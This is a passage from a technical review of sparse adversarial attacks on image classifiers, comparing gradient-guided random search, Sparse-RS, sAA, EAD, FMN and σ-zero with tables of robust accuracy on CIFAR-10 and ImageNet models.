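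The preprint *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* replaces the three searches with one, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Like Sparse-RS, GRS swaps pixels and keeps only the swaps that lower the margin, but it uses the gradient to choose which swaps to try.

1. For every unchanged pixel, predict how much the margin would fall if the pixel moved to its best extreme colour. The prediction is gradient times room to move, summed over the three channels. For every changed pixel, predict how much it currently contributes.
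2. Draw new pixels at random, favouring those with high predicted gains, and draw the same number of old pixels to restore, favouring those with low contributions.
3. Set each new pixel to the extreme colour that the gradient's signs indicate.
4. Run the model. Keep the swap if the margin has fallen, and otherwise undo it and don't propose any of the same pixels again until the search has accepted another swap.

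The second step follows the ranking of new pixels only loosely. A pixel whose predicted gain is four standard deviations above the mean is 2.7 times as likely to enter the draw as an average pixel. The choice of pixels to restore follows its ranking more closely, and the same difference makes a pixel about 55 times as likely to be chosen for restoration.

### Why the gradient can mislead about a whole pixel

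The preprint's Lemma 1 limits how wrong the gradient's prediction can be for one pixel. Let g be the gradient of the margin at that pixel, v the change to its colour and C the number of colour channels. Let λ be the fastest rate at which g can change as the colour changes. Then

|true change in the margin − g·v| ≤ λC/2.

To see why, we can move the pixel gradually from its old colour to its new one. After a fraction t of the move, the gradient has changed by at most λt‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean length of the colour change. The margin's rate of change with respect to t therefore differs from its starting value by at most λt‖v‖². Integrating over the whole move gives a total error of at most λ‖v‖²/2. No channel can change by more than 1, so ‖v‖² is at most C.

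When each channel of a colour pixel moves across its whole range, the error can be as large as 1.5λ. Under the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, each channel moves by at most about 0.03, and the limit on the error is about 1,000 times smaller. The predicted gain is only about 32 times smaller, so the possible error relative to the gain is about 32 times larger for the full-range move.

The lemma shows only that the gradient can fail. The true error may be far below the limit, and the preprint doesn't estimate λ. Many networks also have gradients that jump at certain points, so the smoothness assumption holds only piecewise. The preprint therefore includes a test of how reliable the gradient was in practice, using a search similar to GRS that was paused before step 1,000. For each model, the test used 64 images that the search hadn't yet broken. It compared the gradient's prediction with the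 true change in the margin for every pixel that the search could add in each image.

On nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between predicted and true changes was between 0.10 and 0.28, so a linear prediction accounted for at most about 8% of the variation in the true changes. On five ImageNet models, the correlation was between −0.21 and 0.04. Adding the pixels with the highest predicted gains could weaken the attack. On two robust ImageNet models, the gradient predicted that the top 0.1% of pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but adding them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.

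These figures probably understate how useful the gradient is over a whole attack, because the images had already withstood almost 1,000 steps. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, swaps drawn using the gradient were 2.9 to 10.8 times as likely to lower the margin as Sparse-RS's random swaps just before step 100, but only 2.1 to 4.6 times as likely just before step 1,000.

The gradient was also better at ranking changed pixels by their contribution than at ranking new pixels. On the robust ImageNet models, its ranking had a correlation with the true ranking of 0.63 to 0.65 for changed pixels and 0.06 to 0.12 for new ones. GRS therefore follows the gradient's ranking of changed pixels more closely.

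This ranking of changed pixels was also more reliable on models where Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS. Across 12 CIFAR-10 models, the correlation was at least 0.36 on the five where Sparse-PGD did better and at most 0.25 on the seven where Sparse-RS did better. That would explain why sAA needs both attacks, but the evidence is only suggestive because there were only 12 models and several reliability measures to choose from.

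### What a loss check is worth when the gradient is useless

The preprint also gives a numerical example of the value of rejecting bad steps. In the example, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and each of these lowers the margin by the same amount. An attack has a budget of 20 pixels and needs ten of them to be helpful. The gradient carries no information about which pixels are helpful.

An attack that makes random swaps and keeps only improvements collects helpful pixels one at a time. If it starts with none, about one swap in 20 adds a helpful pixel. Once it has nine, the next improvement requires a swap that adds one of the other 41 helpful pixels and removes one of the 11 unhelpful pixels in the current set, which happens about once in 45 tries. Collecting ten helpful pixels takes about 300 steps in total.

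An attack that accepts every step cannot retain the helpful pixels it finds. It succeeds only if ten of them are in the support at the same time, which has a probability of at most about one in 7 × 10⁷ per step.

This is a calculation from a simple model of an extreme case, not a measurement. PGD0 and Sparse-PGD break many inputs within 10,000 iterations, so their gradients must usually carry some information. One of the model's assumptions has support, because the sum of the separate effects of adding one pixel and removing another had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the true effect of the swap. Poor predictions for single pixels were therefore a much bigger problem than interactions between the two pixels in a swap.

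### GRS against the other attacks

The preprint's main comparison covers 13 settings with CIFAR-10 models and five with ImageNet models, where the budget was 50 pixels. Every attack had 10,000 iterations or queries, and the test images were separate from those used to tune GRS. The table shows robust accuracy in six of the 18 settings, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The last column is for a version of GRS that accepts every swap.

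| Model (training) | k | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, better variant | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS | GRS, no loss check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ordinary) | 5 | 23.5% | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (L-infinity) | 20 | 23.7% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 26.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (L2) | 20 | 15.1% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (Sparse-PGD) | 20 | 85.1% | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 87.2% |
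| ImageNet ResNet-50 (ordinary) | 50 | 48.2% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 27.3% |
| ImageNet transformer (L-infinity) | 50 | 55.1% | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 43.7% |

GRS was significantly stronger than sAA in eight of the 18 settings, significantly weaker in one, and not significantly different in the other nine. In 17 settings, it matched or beat the best single attack in sAA and was either stronger than the whole ensemble or within one percentage point of it.

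GRS lost to sAA on the L2-trained model in the table, where GRS left 6.4% robust accuracy and sAA left 4.7%. An earlier version of GRS, about equally strong on CIFAR-10, still left 5.6% with 23,000 steps, so a shortage of computation doesn't fully explain the loss. GRS also lost on the ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 100 pixels, where it left 0.9% and sAA left 0.3%, and in one of three runs with 50 pixels. In each of these cases, Sparse-PGD did better than Sparse-RS, so sAA seems to keep an advantage on some models where plain gradient steps work well.

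GRS uses three units of computation per surviving input, compared with seven for sAA. In timed runs on three CIFAR-10 models, GRS was 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as sAA. But those runs applied all three members of sAA to every image, whereas sAA normally skips images that an earlier member has broken. The practical speedup is therefore smaller when a model is easy to break.

Each attack breaks some images that the other misses. On the ImageNet transformer, robust accuracy was 26.4% under GRS and 28.4% under sAA, but 23.4% when an image counted as broken if either attack succeeded. Adding GRS to the sAA ensemble could therefore be useful even where GRS can't replace it.

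PGD0's worst result relative to the other attacks is on the ordinary ResNet-50, where it left 48.2% of inputs unbroken and sAA left 2.6%. Some of this gap probably comes from PGD0's settings. Croce and colleagues had also attacked an ordinarily trained ImageNet ResNet-50 with a limit of 50 changed pixels, and their PGD0 left only 18.8% unbroken. The two papers' results for Sparse-RS are close, at 4.2% and 5.3%, so a difference in the images or the network is unlikely to explain the 29-point difference between their PGD0 results. In Croce and colleagues' tests, a version of PGD0 that had to estimate the gradient from the model's scores also left 48.2% unbroken.

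The step size may be responsible. The preprint lists only one for PGD0, 471, which suits CIFAR-10. An ImageNet image has 150,528 entries, so the average change per entry falls from 0.15 to 0.003, and small steps lock the support. Running PGD0 100 times per image, for 100 steps each, evidently didn't make up for the small steps. Even the better figure of 18.8% is more than four times what Sparse-RS left on the same network.

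### Locked supports and unchecked steps

Removing the loss check weakened GRS more than any other change the preprint tested, leaving 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more of the inputs unbroken across ten settings. The gradient mattered much less. On five CIFAR-10 models, replacing all gradient-guided choices with Sparse-RS's random ones weakened the earlier version of GRS by only 1.3 to 5.9 points.

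GRS always keeps exactly k pixels changed and never projects, so a pixel-count attack can fail badly without projection. GRS also did worse when it followed its ranking of new pixels more closely, leaving 13.0% and 11.0% of inputs unbroken on two robust ImageNet models, compared with 7.4% and 7.8% at the looser setting. This counts against Zhong and Liu's explanation that projection turns updates away from the gradient, because if that were the whole problem, an attack that followed the gradient closely should do well.

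An attack can still work well without checking the loss after each step. Sparse-PGD accepts every step, and it beat the unchecked version of GRS in all six settings in the table, by 6.7 to 23.6 points. This is probably because Sparse-PGD's scores add up evidence from many iterations, while GRS draws its pixels at random and at first replaces four fifths of the support in one swap. Without a loss check, GRS can lose in one step what it gained in the last ten. The size of the check's effect therefore shows how much GRS depends on it, and PGD0 might gain much less from one. PGD0 would also need some randomness to use a check, because after rejecting a step it would compute the same gradient and propose the same step again.

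The main evidence for locking is Zhong and Liu's experiment. Every version of the attack accepted all its steps, yet robust accuracy fell from 58.0% to 18.1% when pixels could enter the support more easily. The 2025 preprint on the GreedyPixel attack provides some further evidence. It reports results for a version that changes only the k pixels with the strongest gradients on the clean image, so its support is fixed from the start. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, this version failed on 48% to 69% of inputs, while PGD0 failed on 15% to 30%.

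Whether an attack gains more from checking the loss or from handling its support better seems to depend on the model. On the CIFAR-10 model trained with Sparse-PGD, the attacks that accept every step left 80.5% to 87.2% of inputs unbroken, and those that check the loss left 58.0% to 61.4%. The gradient is misleading on that model, with a correlation of −0.13 between predicted and true changes, so how an attack manages its support makes little difference if it never checks the result. On the L2-trained model, where the gradient is more reliable, Sparse-PGD without a check was stronger than Sparse-RS with one, and PGD0 was well behind both. Better handling of the support accounts for more of the difference on models like that.

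The results on the model trained with Sparse-PGD don't fit this account. The gradient's rankings were misleading at the states the preprint measured, yet GRS still broke 3.4 percentage points more inputs than Sparse-RS. GRS also became slightly weaker when it chose pixels at random. The gradient may help at other stages of the search or on other images, but the preprint doesn't establish whether it does.

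## Experiments with attacks whose budget can change

A perturbation that has used up its budget is hard to improve. L1 projection removes most of a dense step, and L0 projection can keep a useful pixel out of the set of changed pixels indefinitely. The attacks in this section let the perturbation grow and shrink during the search, so a new change doesn't immediately have to replace an old one. Some add the norm to the loss as a penalty. Others approximate the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes, and solve for the smallest step across it. A third group limits the perturbation's size but raises or lowers the limit depending on whether the current image fools the model.

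### Penalties in place of a ball

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, replaced the L1 ball with a penalty. Their elastic-net attack (EAD) looks for the valid image that minimises

c·f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

The function f measures how far the attacker's chosen wrong class is from having the highest score, and it is zero once that class scores highest. After that, only the two penalties affect the perturbation, shrinking it until the prediction changes back. With β = 0, this is the Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack, which was the leading L2 attack at the time.

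Each EAD iteration takes a gradient step on f and the L2 term, applies soft thresholding as L1 projection does, and clips the image to the box. EAD always uses β as its threshold, whereas projection chooses the threshold to meet the budget. For the changes (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1), thresholding with β = 0.2 gives (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), the same as projection with a budget of 1. If the second change were 0.8, the same β would give (0.7, 0.6, 0, 0), with an L1 norm of 1.3, while projection would use a threshold of 0.35 and give (0.55, 0.45, 0, 0).

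The table gives the average L1 norm of successful perturbations targeting a randomly chosen wrong class. The iterated L1 step runs for ten iterations, each dividing the gradient by its L1 norm.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated L1 step | 32.9 | 17.5 | 526 |
| C&W (L2) | 22.5 | 13.6 | 232 |
| EAD, keeping the smallest L1 norm | 14.1 | 6.1 | 40.9 |

All three attacks succeeded every time, except that the iterated L1 step succeeded 77% of the time on ImageNet. The comparison is weak evidence about fixed versus moving budgets, because Chen and colleagues also chose the iterated step's budget separately for each image, taking the smallest successful one from a fine grid. That attack also never needed projection or rescaling, because each of its ten steps had a norm of one tenth of the budget, so their sum could not exceed it.

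The iterated L1 step was weak because of its direction. Dividing a gradient by a different norm changes its length but not its direction, so the "L1" attack produced L2 perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the average norms imply that the effective number of changed entries, (‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂)², was about 1,220 for the iterated L1 step, 1,230 for its L2 counterpart, and 98 for EAD. EAD also used far more computation, with 1,000 iterations for each of nine values of c.

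Chen and colleagues also tested the L1 penalty without thresholding, using the C&W attack's change of variable and optimiser. On MNIST with β = 0.01, the average L1 norm was 22.3 without thresholding and 13.6 with it. They conclude that ordinary gradient optimisers handle the L1 penalty badly. But the two versions didn't apply equally strong penalties. The standard thresholding algorithm subtracts β times the step size, whereas EAD subtracts β itself, so EAD's effective penalty weight is β divided by the step size. With an initial step size of 0.01, that weight starts at 1, a hundred times the weight in the version without thresholding, and rises as the step size falls. The heavier penalty could explain part of the difference.

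Other penalties favour sparsity more strongly than L1. GSE, a 2025 attack that looks for groups of changed pixels, includes a step based on the 1/2-quasinorm, which adds up the square roots of the absolute changes. Four changes of 0.25 give a sum of 2 and one change of 1 gives a sum of 1, while the L1 norm is 1 in both cases. The corresponding thresholding step also shrinks large changes less than L1 thresholding does. With a penalty weight of 0.125, it sets any change below 0.375 to zero but reduces a change of 1 only to about 0.94. However, the penalty is not convex, so the search can get stuck in a local minimum.

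A penalty can also be used with a fixed budget, rather than to find the smallest perturbation. Constrained Gradient Descent does this by putting the constraint in the loss, so gradient steps can move the perturbation back towards the allowed set.

### Crossing a flat approximation of the boundary

SparseFool, the minimum-norm attack from Modas and colleagues, treats the decision boundary near the image as flat and finds a sparse perturbation that crosses it. If the prediction hasn't changed because the true boundary curves away, the attack makes a new flat approximation and repeats. It needs neither a norm ball nor a penalty weight.

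When the boundary is flat, the smallest L1 perturbation can be found with the filling rule for the box-aware step, except that filling stops when it reaches a required gain instead of a budget. Suppose the gradient is (3, 2, 1, 1), the room to move is (0.5, 0.4, 1, 1) and the attacker needs a gain of 2. Moving the first entry to its limit gives a gain of 1.5, and moving the second by 0.25 adds the remaining 0.5, for a total L1 norm of 0.75.

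SparseFool is fast, but how well it works depends on how flat the decision boundary is over changes as large as a whole pixel value. In *σ-zero*, Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024) tested it on four robust CIFAR-10 models. Its median perturbation changed 69 of the 3,072 entries on one model and at least 3,070 on the other three. Perturbations that change almost every entry suggest that the search, or the implementation they used, had failed.

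### DDN moves the radius of an L2 sphere

Penalty attacks need a suitable weight on misclassification for each image. If it is too small, the attack fails, and if it is too large, the perturbation is bigger than necessary. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best weight for the C&W attack on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

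Their attack, DDN, has no such weight. It starts with a radius of 1 and repeats four operations:

1. Add a step of set length along the gradient of the loss.
2. Reduce the radius by 5% if the previous image fooled the model, and increase it by 5% if not.
3. Rescale the perturbation so that its L2 norm equals the radius exactly.
4. Clip the image to the box.

Rescaling preserves a perturbation's direction under every norm. This is harmless in DDN because, under L2, the search settles on the right direction. At the closest point of the boundary, the gradient is parallel to the perturbation, so a further step and rescaling change only the perturbation's length, moving it back and forth across the boundary. A 5% increase in the radius followed by a 5% decrease leaves it 0.25% smaller, which refines the result.

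Under L1, by contrast, gradient steps with rescaling settle on the wrong perturbation even if the loss is linear.

On CIFAR-10, DDN reached a median L2 norm of 0.133 with 100 gradient computations per image. C&W reached 0.145 with about 36,000, and 0.162 when limited to 100 iterations. On MNIST, C&W did slightly better, with a median of 1.412 compared with 1.434 for 1,000 iterations of DDN. DDN's success rate was 100% on both datasets. On ImageNet, 1,000 iterations of DDN gave a median of 0.319. DeepFool, an L2 attack that uses a flat approximation of the boundary, reached 0.266 with about 41 gradient computations but failed on 1.5% of images.

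C&W, DeepFool and DDN all let the norm vary. The experiment therefore shows that adjusting the radius can take much less computation than searching for a penalty weight. It doesn't compare either approach with an attack that has a fixed norm budget.

### FMN extends the moving radius to sparse norms

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) adapted DDN to the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. The resulting attack, FMN, lowers the margin over repeated iterations, each with three parts.

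1. **Set the radius.** Until the attack has fooled the model once, the radius is the current norm plus a linear estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary. After that, the radius grows by a small percentage whenever the current image fails and shrinks by the same percentage whenever it succeeds, never exceeding the smallest successful norm so far.
2. **Take a step.** The attack moves along the gradient, scaled to a set L2 length.
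3. **Return to the allowed set.** If the perturbation is too large, the attack projects it onto the ball, then clips it to the box.

Both the step length and the percentage shrink over the run, so the search settles near the boundary.

The linear estimate divides the margin by a norm of the gradient. With a margin of 1.5 and the gradient (3, 2, 1, 1), the first radius is 1.5/3 = 0.5 for L1, about 0.39 for L2 and about 0.21 for L-infinity. If the boundary were flat, each radius would be the smallest budget at which the steepest step crosses it. FMN initializes its radius to zero but replaces it with this estimate before the first step, so the search always has a bound.

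Increasing the radius could free an attack that is stuck on one set of pixels. In the earlier example with a limit of two pixels and changes of (0.9, 0.8, 0.3), projection always removed the change to the third pixel. If the limit rises to three, that change is kept and accumulates. When the limit falls back to two after the attack succeeds, the change to the third pixel may be larger than one of the others and replace it.

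Pintor and colleagues say that DDN's constant rescaling hurts it under sparse norms by stopping the attack from exploring nearby perturbations. The convergence argument against L1 rescaling supports this claim, but their experiments don't isolate the effect of rescaling. They ran DDN only under L2, and FMN also differs from DDN in the loss, the first radius, the shrinking percentage and the option to start from an image that already fools the model. FMN's method of returning to the allowed set is also flawed, because it projects and clips in separate steps, which can leave part of an L1 budget unused.

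The main competitor to FMN under L0 was the Brendel and Bethge (BB) attack, which starts from an image the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the clean image. With one configuration for all images, FMN's median perturbation changed 11, 17 and 16 entries on three robust CIFAR-10 models, and BB's changed 28, 44 and 32. When both attacks were run 10 to 16 times and only the best result for each image was counted, the medians were 8, 11 and 14 for FMN and 8, 12 and 13 for BB. FMN was therefore mostly more reliable and faster under L0. It came within 10% of its final median after 37 to 71 queries, while BB needed 58 to 497.

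One experiment compares FMN with a fixed-budget attack on two normally trained ImageNet networks. The table shows each attack's success rate with 1,000 queries per image.

| Budget | ResNet-18: PGD | ResNet-18: FMN | VGG16: PGD | VGG16: FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 1.0 | 31.4% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| L2, 0.15 | 61.7% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 66.2% |
| L-infinity, 0.0004 | 51.0% | 55.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

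FMN's lead is largest under L1, at 7.0 and 9.4 percentage points, as one would expect if a fixed ball mainly hurts sparse attacks. But the lead could have causes other than the moving radius. PGD had no standard form for L1 at the time, and Pintor and colleagues don't specify the L1 step they used. A dense step with rescaling would have put PGD at a disadvantage from the start. FMN's shrinking step length may also have helped.

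### σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth function

The number of changed entries gives a gradient method nothing to follow, because it stays constant until an entry reaches exactly zero. Cinà and colleagues replace it with

‖δ‖₀ ≈ Σ δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

The function maps a change of 1 to 0.999, a change of 0.1 to 0.91 and a change of 0.01 to 0.09. It is steepest at a change of about 0.018, where its slope is about 10,000 times the slope at a change of 1. Minimising it therefore pushes small changes towards zero and hardly affects large ones, whereas an L1 penalty pushes all changes equally.

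The attack, called σ-zero, minimises a misclassification loss plus this approximate count divided by the number of entries. The loss is the margin plus 1 while the model is still correct, and zero once it is wrong. Like EAD's f, the loss stops affecting the perturbation once the attack succeeds, but σ-zero has no weight to tune. Each iteration works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the whole objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
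2. Move against it by the step size, which starts at 1 and shrinks over the run, and clip the image to the box.
3. Set every change smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3.
4. Raise τ slightly if the image now fools the model, and lower it slightly if not.
5. Save the perturbation if it fools the model with fewer changed entries than any before.

Suppose the image fools the model with changes of (0.9, 0.6, 0.3), and the step size is 0.1. Only the approximate count now has a gradient, and after normalisation the three entries move towards zero by about 0.004, 0.013 and 0.1. The third falls to 0.2, which is below the threshold, so the attack removes it. If the model is then correct again, the margin again controls the update and can bring in a different entry. Early in the run, the entry with the largest gradient moves by up to 1 in one step, so it can pass the threshold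 however large the older changes are. Under L0 projection, the same entry would have to become larger than one of the older changes.

The attack's ablation removes components one at a time. The table gives the median number of changed entries on two CIFAR-10 models. (Their labels in the ablation don't match the rest of the paper, but the results identify them as two models trained against L1 attacks.)

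| Version of σ-zero | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 32 | 20 |
| Threshold fixed at 0.3 | 32 | 21 |
| Gradient not normalised | 65 | 46 |
| Gradient not normalised, threshold fixed | 505 | 144 |
| No threshold | 3,070 | 3,068 |

The attack needs a threshold, but adjusting it makes almost no difference as long as the attack normalises the gradient. Without normalisation, the gradient of the approximate count is so small that a change of 0.3 would shrink by only about 0.00002 per iteration at the initial step size. In that case, a rising threshold is probably the only thing that removes surplus changes.

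The σ-zero ablation comes closer than anything else in these papers to isolating the effect of a changing budget, but it doesn't succeed. A fixed threshold sets a minimum size for each change without fixing the number of changes, so the L0 norm can still vary in every row. The ablation shows that σ-zero hardly needs its adaptive threshold, but not what would happen if the number of changes were fixed.

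### Comparisons by number of entries

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other minimum-norm attacks, giving each 1,000 iterations. The table shows the median number of changed entries. The BB attack started from an image that the model already misclassified.

| Model (training) | EAD | FMN | BB | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (L-infinity) | 90 | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 (L2) | 360 | 33 | 17 | 15 |
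| CIFAR-10 (L1) | 800 | 52 | 34 | 32 |
| ImageNet ResNet-18 (ordinary) | 460 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| ImageNet transformer (L-infinity) | 572 | 58 | 31 | 23 |

All four attacks fooled the model on every image when the number of changes was unlimited. EAD still did badly, partly because it minimises a mixture of L1 and L2, and neither norm heavily penalises many tiny changes. BB came close to σ-zero but took 232 seconds per image on the ImageNet ResNet-18, while σ-zero took 1.2 seconds.

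These attacks all have flexible budgets, but their medians on the same model differ by factors of up to 92, so a flexible budget alone doesn't make an attack good at finding sparse perturbations.

A second experiment compares σ-zero with fixed-budget attacks. σ-zero stopped as soon as it found a successful perturbation within the norm budget. The gradient attacks had 1,000 iterations and Sparse-RS had 2,000 queries. The original success rates include images that the model misclassified before the attack, so the table shows them converted to robust accuracy, where lower figures mean a stronger attack.

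| Model (training) | Limit in entries | PGD0 | Sparse-RS | Sparse-PGD, better variant | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (L-infinity) | 24 | 61.8% | 27.5% | 33.6% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (L2) | 24 | 67.6% | 40.8% | 35.2% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (L1) | 24 | 77.0% | 69.1% | 63.8% | 61.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (L1, second model) | 24 | 65.7% | 50.7% | 44.1% | 44.3% |
| ImageNet ResNet-18 (ordinary) | 100 | Not tested | 10.7% | 4.6% | 0.3% |
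| ImageNet transformer (L-infinity) | 100 | Not tested | 54.1% | 33.7% | 21.2% |

σ-zero won every comparison in the table except those on the second L1-trained model, where Sparse-PGD was slightly stronger at all three limits tested. On this evidence alone, a flexible budget looks like a clear advantage.

### The ranking changes when the limit counts pixels

The unreviewed preprint *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports very different results. With a limit of 20 pixels and 10,000 iterations, σ-zero failed to break 18.8% to 37.1% of inputs on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, while sAA failed on 4.7% to 13.7%. Even PGD0, which lost to σ-zero by wide margins in the previous table, beat it on six of the nine models. The results on ImageNet, with a limit of 50 pixels, were much closer.

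| Model (training) | k | Best single attack in sAA | GRS | σ-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet (L-infinity) | 20 | 5.8% | 3.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet (L2) | 20 | 10.7% | 7.5% | 37.1% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, Salman (L-infinity) | 50 | 9.5% | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, Wong (L-infinity) | 50 | 9.3% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| ImageNet transformer (L-infinity) | 50 | 30.5% | 26.4% | 37.2% |

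On the two ResNet-50 models, σ-zero did not differ significantly from GRS and broke more inputs than any single attack in sAA. GRS was significantly stronger than σ-zero on the other three ImageNet models.

The most likely reason for the reversal is that σ-zero minimises the number of changed entries, while the preprint counted changed pixels. A perturbation of 25 entries in 25 different pixels exceeds a limit of 20 pixels, but one of 45 entries in 15 pixels satisfies it. If σ-zero finds both, it saves the first and discards the second. It also was not given the limit, so it couldn't stop when it found a perturbation that met it.

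The size of the shortfall fits this explanation. On robust CIFAR-10 models, σ-zero's median perturbation changes 11 to 32 entries, close to the limit of 20 pixels, so whether it meets the limit can depend on how many entries share a pixel. On the four ImageNet models with medians in Cinà and colleagues' main results, the median is only 3 to 23 entries, which meets a limit of 50 pixels even if every entry is in a different pixel.

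Both papers include the ImageNet transformer, but the two attacks rank in opposite order on it. With a limit of 100 entries, σ-zero left 21.2% of inputs unbroken and Sparse-PGD left 33.7%. With a limit of 50 pixels, σ-zero left 37.2% and Sparse-PGD left 30.5%. The number of iterations also differed, and neither result shows which attack is better in general. Applying σ-zero's smooth count and threshold to whole pixels would make the comparison fairer.

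### Why the two kinds of attack are hard to compare

Even when computation is measured in the same units, the two kinds of attack use it differently. A minimum-norm attack keeps running after its first success to try to remove changes, and one run gives results for every budget. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each budget, but it can use the whole run to search for a success at that budget. Measuring computation at a single budget therefore favours the fixed-budget attack, while the minimum-norm attack has the advantage when the comparison covers a whole curve of results across budgets.

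Researchers can convert a minimum-norm attack into a fixed-budget attack, or the reverse, but the conversion changes the attack. Stopping σ-zero once it reaches a given budget saves queries, but its updates are still designed to reduce the norm below that budget. HORNET converts a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm attack by searching over budgets. For an image with 3,072 entries, a binary search would need at most 12 runs, provided that the attack succeeds at every budget larger than one at which it has succeeded, which imperfect attacks don't guarantee.

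The usual summary figures also measure different things. A median of 11 entries means half the images need 11 or fewer, but robust accuracy at 24 entries depends on how many images need more than 24. A 100% success rate with no limit is even weaker evidence, since an attack that can change the whole image should nearly always succeed.

Finally, the number of iterations can determine which attack performs best. Sparse-RS had 2,000 queries in the main tests by Cinà and colleagues and 10,000 in the GRS preprint, and random search benefits greatly from the extra queries. Cinà and colleagues also ran the gradient attacks for 5,000 iterations and Sparse-RS for 10,000. They report that σ-zero either beat or complemented the other attacks in these runs, a weaker claim than the one they make for shorter runs.

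### How much a flexible budget contributes

The best evidence for a flexible budget comes from L1-APGD, whose radius shrinks from three times the budget to the budget itself. Croce and Hein ran it with and without that schedule, keeping everything else the same, and the schedule helped on both models they tested. That supports searching in a larger ball first, although the schedule is set in advance, while FMN adjusts its radius depending on whether the attack is succeeding.

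It is less clear whether adjusting the budget according to the attack's success helps. In the L1 tests by Shirian and colleagues, FMN's success rate was within about one percentage point of L1-APGD's on four of the five convolutional networks and about five points lower on the fifth. FMN did much better than L1-APGD on the vision transformer, but so did SLIDE, which keeps its budget fixed.

GRS and Sparse-PGD search well without ever exceeding their pixel budgets. Both let new pixels replace old ones, as a growing radius or a falling threshold also does. A flexible budget can therefore free a locked support, but it isn't the only way to do so. Running FMN with its radius fixed at the final budget, and with the same loss, steps and projection, would measure how much the flexibility contributes.

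## Measured sparse robustness of models trained for L2 or L-infinity

Most published robust models are trained against L2 or L-infinity perturbations, and their headline scores usually cover only the norm used in training. The stronger sparse attacks can test these models on perturbations that neither their training nor those scores covered.

### How far a sparse change lies outside the usual budgets

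Moving 20 colour pixels across their full range changes 60 entries by 1 each. That change has an L2 norm of √60, or about 7.7, which is more than 15 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. Its L-infinity norm is 1, about 32 times the usual 8/255.

Few pixels start at an extreme colour, so a real attack moves most entries by less than 1. Suppose pixel values were uniform between 0 and 1 and each entry moved to a random end of its range. The average squared change would then be 1/3, and the L2 norm of a 20-pixel change would be about √20, or 4.5, which is still nine times the budget.

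The only 20-pixel changes inside the usual balls are faint. If all 60 entries change equally, each can move by at most 0.065 within the L2 budget and by 0.031 within the L-infinity budget. Even perfect robustness inside either ball would therefore not guarantee robustness to 20 pixels changing from black to white, though a model may well withstand more than it was trained to.

The 20-pixel test allows different perturbations from the usual tests, so a model could pass either kind and fail the other. For example, changing every entry by 0.03 fits the L-infinity budget but alters all 1,024 pixels.

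### An early test on MNIST

In 2017, a group at MIT led by Aleksander Madry invited researchers to attack an MNIST network that it had adversarially trained against L-infinity perturbations. The contest allowed each pixel to change by at most 0.3. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped this limit and used EAD, the elastic-net attack, which penalises the L1 norm. EAD produced adversarial images that transferred to the contest model. Some pixels changed by well over 0.3, but Sharma and Chen judged the overall distortion to be slight.

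This kind of failure is especially easy to understand on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are close to black or white. A network could therefore resist every change below 0.3 by effectively rounding each pixel, but rounding gives no protection against a change of 0.6. Photographs have many intermediate values, so the MNIST result didn't show how well L-infinity training would work on them.

### CIFAR-10 models with 20 changed pixels

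The unreviewed preprint *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports sparse robustness for nine networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarially trained models. The table first lists the leaderboard's figures, rounded to whole percentages, for accuracy on clean images and robust accuracy under the training norm at the usual budget. The last two columns give the preprint's figures for robust accuracy when an attack can change at most 20 pixels. The first of these is for GRS, a gradient-guided random search, and the second counts an image as broken if either GRS or sAA succeeds. Each label gives the architecture and the first author of the work behind the model.

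| Model | Training norm | Clean | Training norm score | GRS | GRS or sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Gowal | L-infinity | 87% | 59% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
| ResNet-18, Sehwag | L-infinity | 85% | 56% | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| WideResNet, Cui | L-infinity | 92% | 68% | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| WideResNet, Wang | L-infinity | 92% | 67% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| XCiT, Debenedetti | L-infinity | 90% | 56% | 8.5% | 7.4% |
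| ResNet-18, Rade | L2 | 91% | 76% | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-18, Sehwag | L2 | 90% | 74% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
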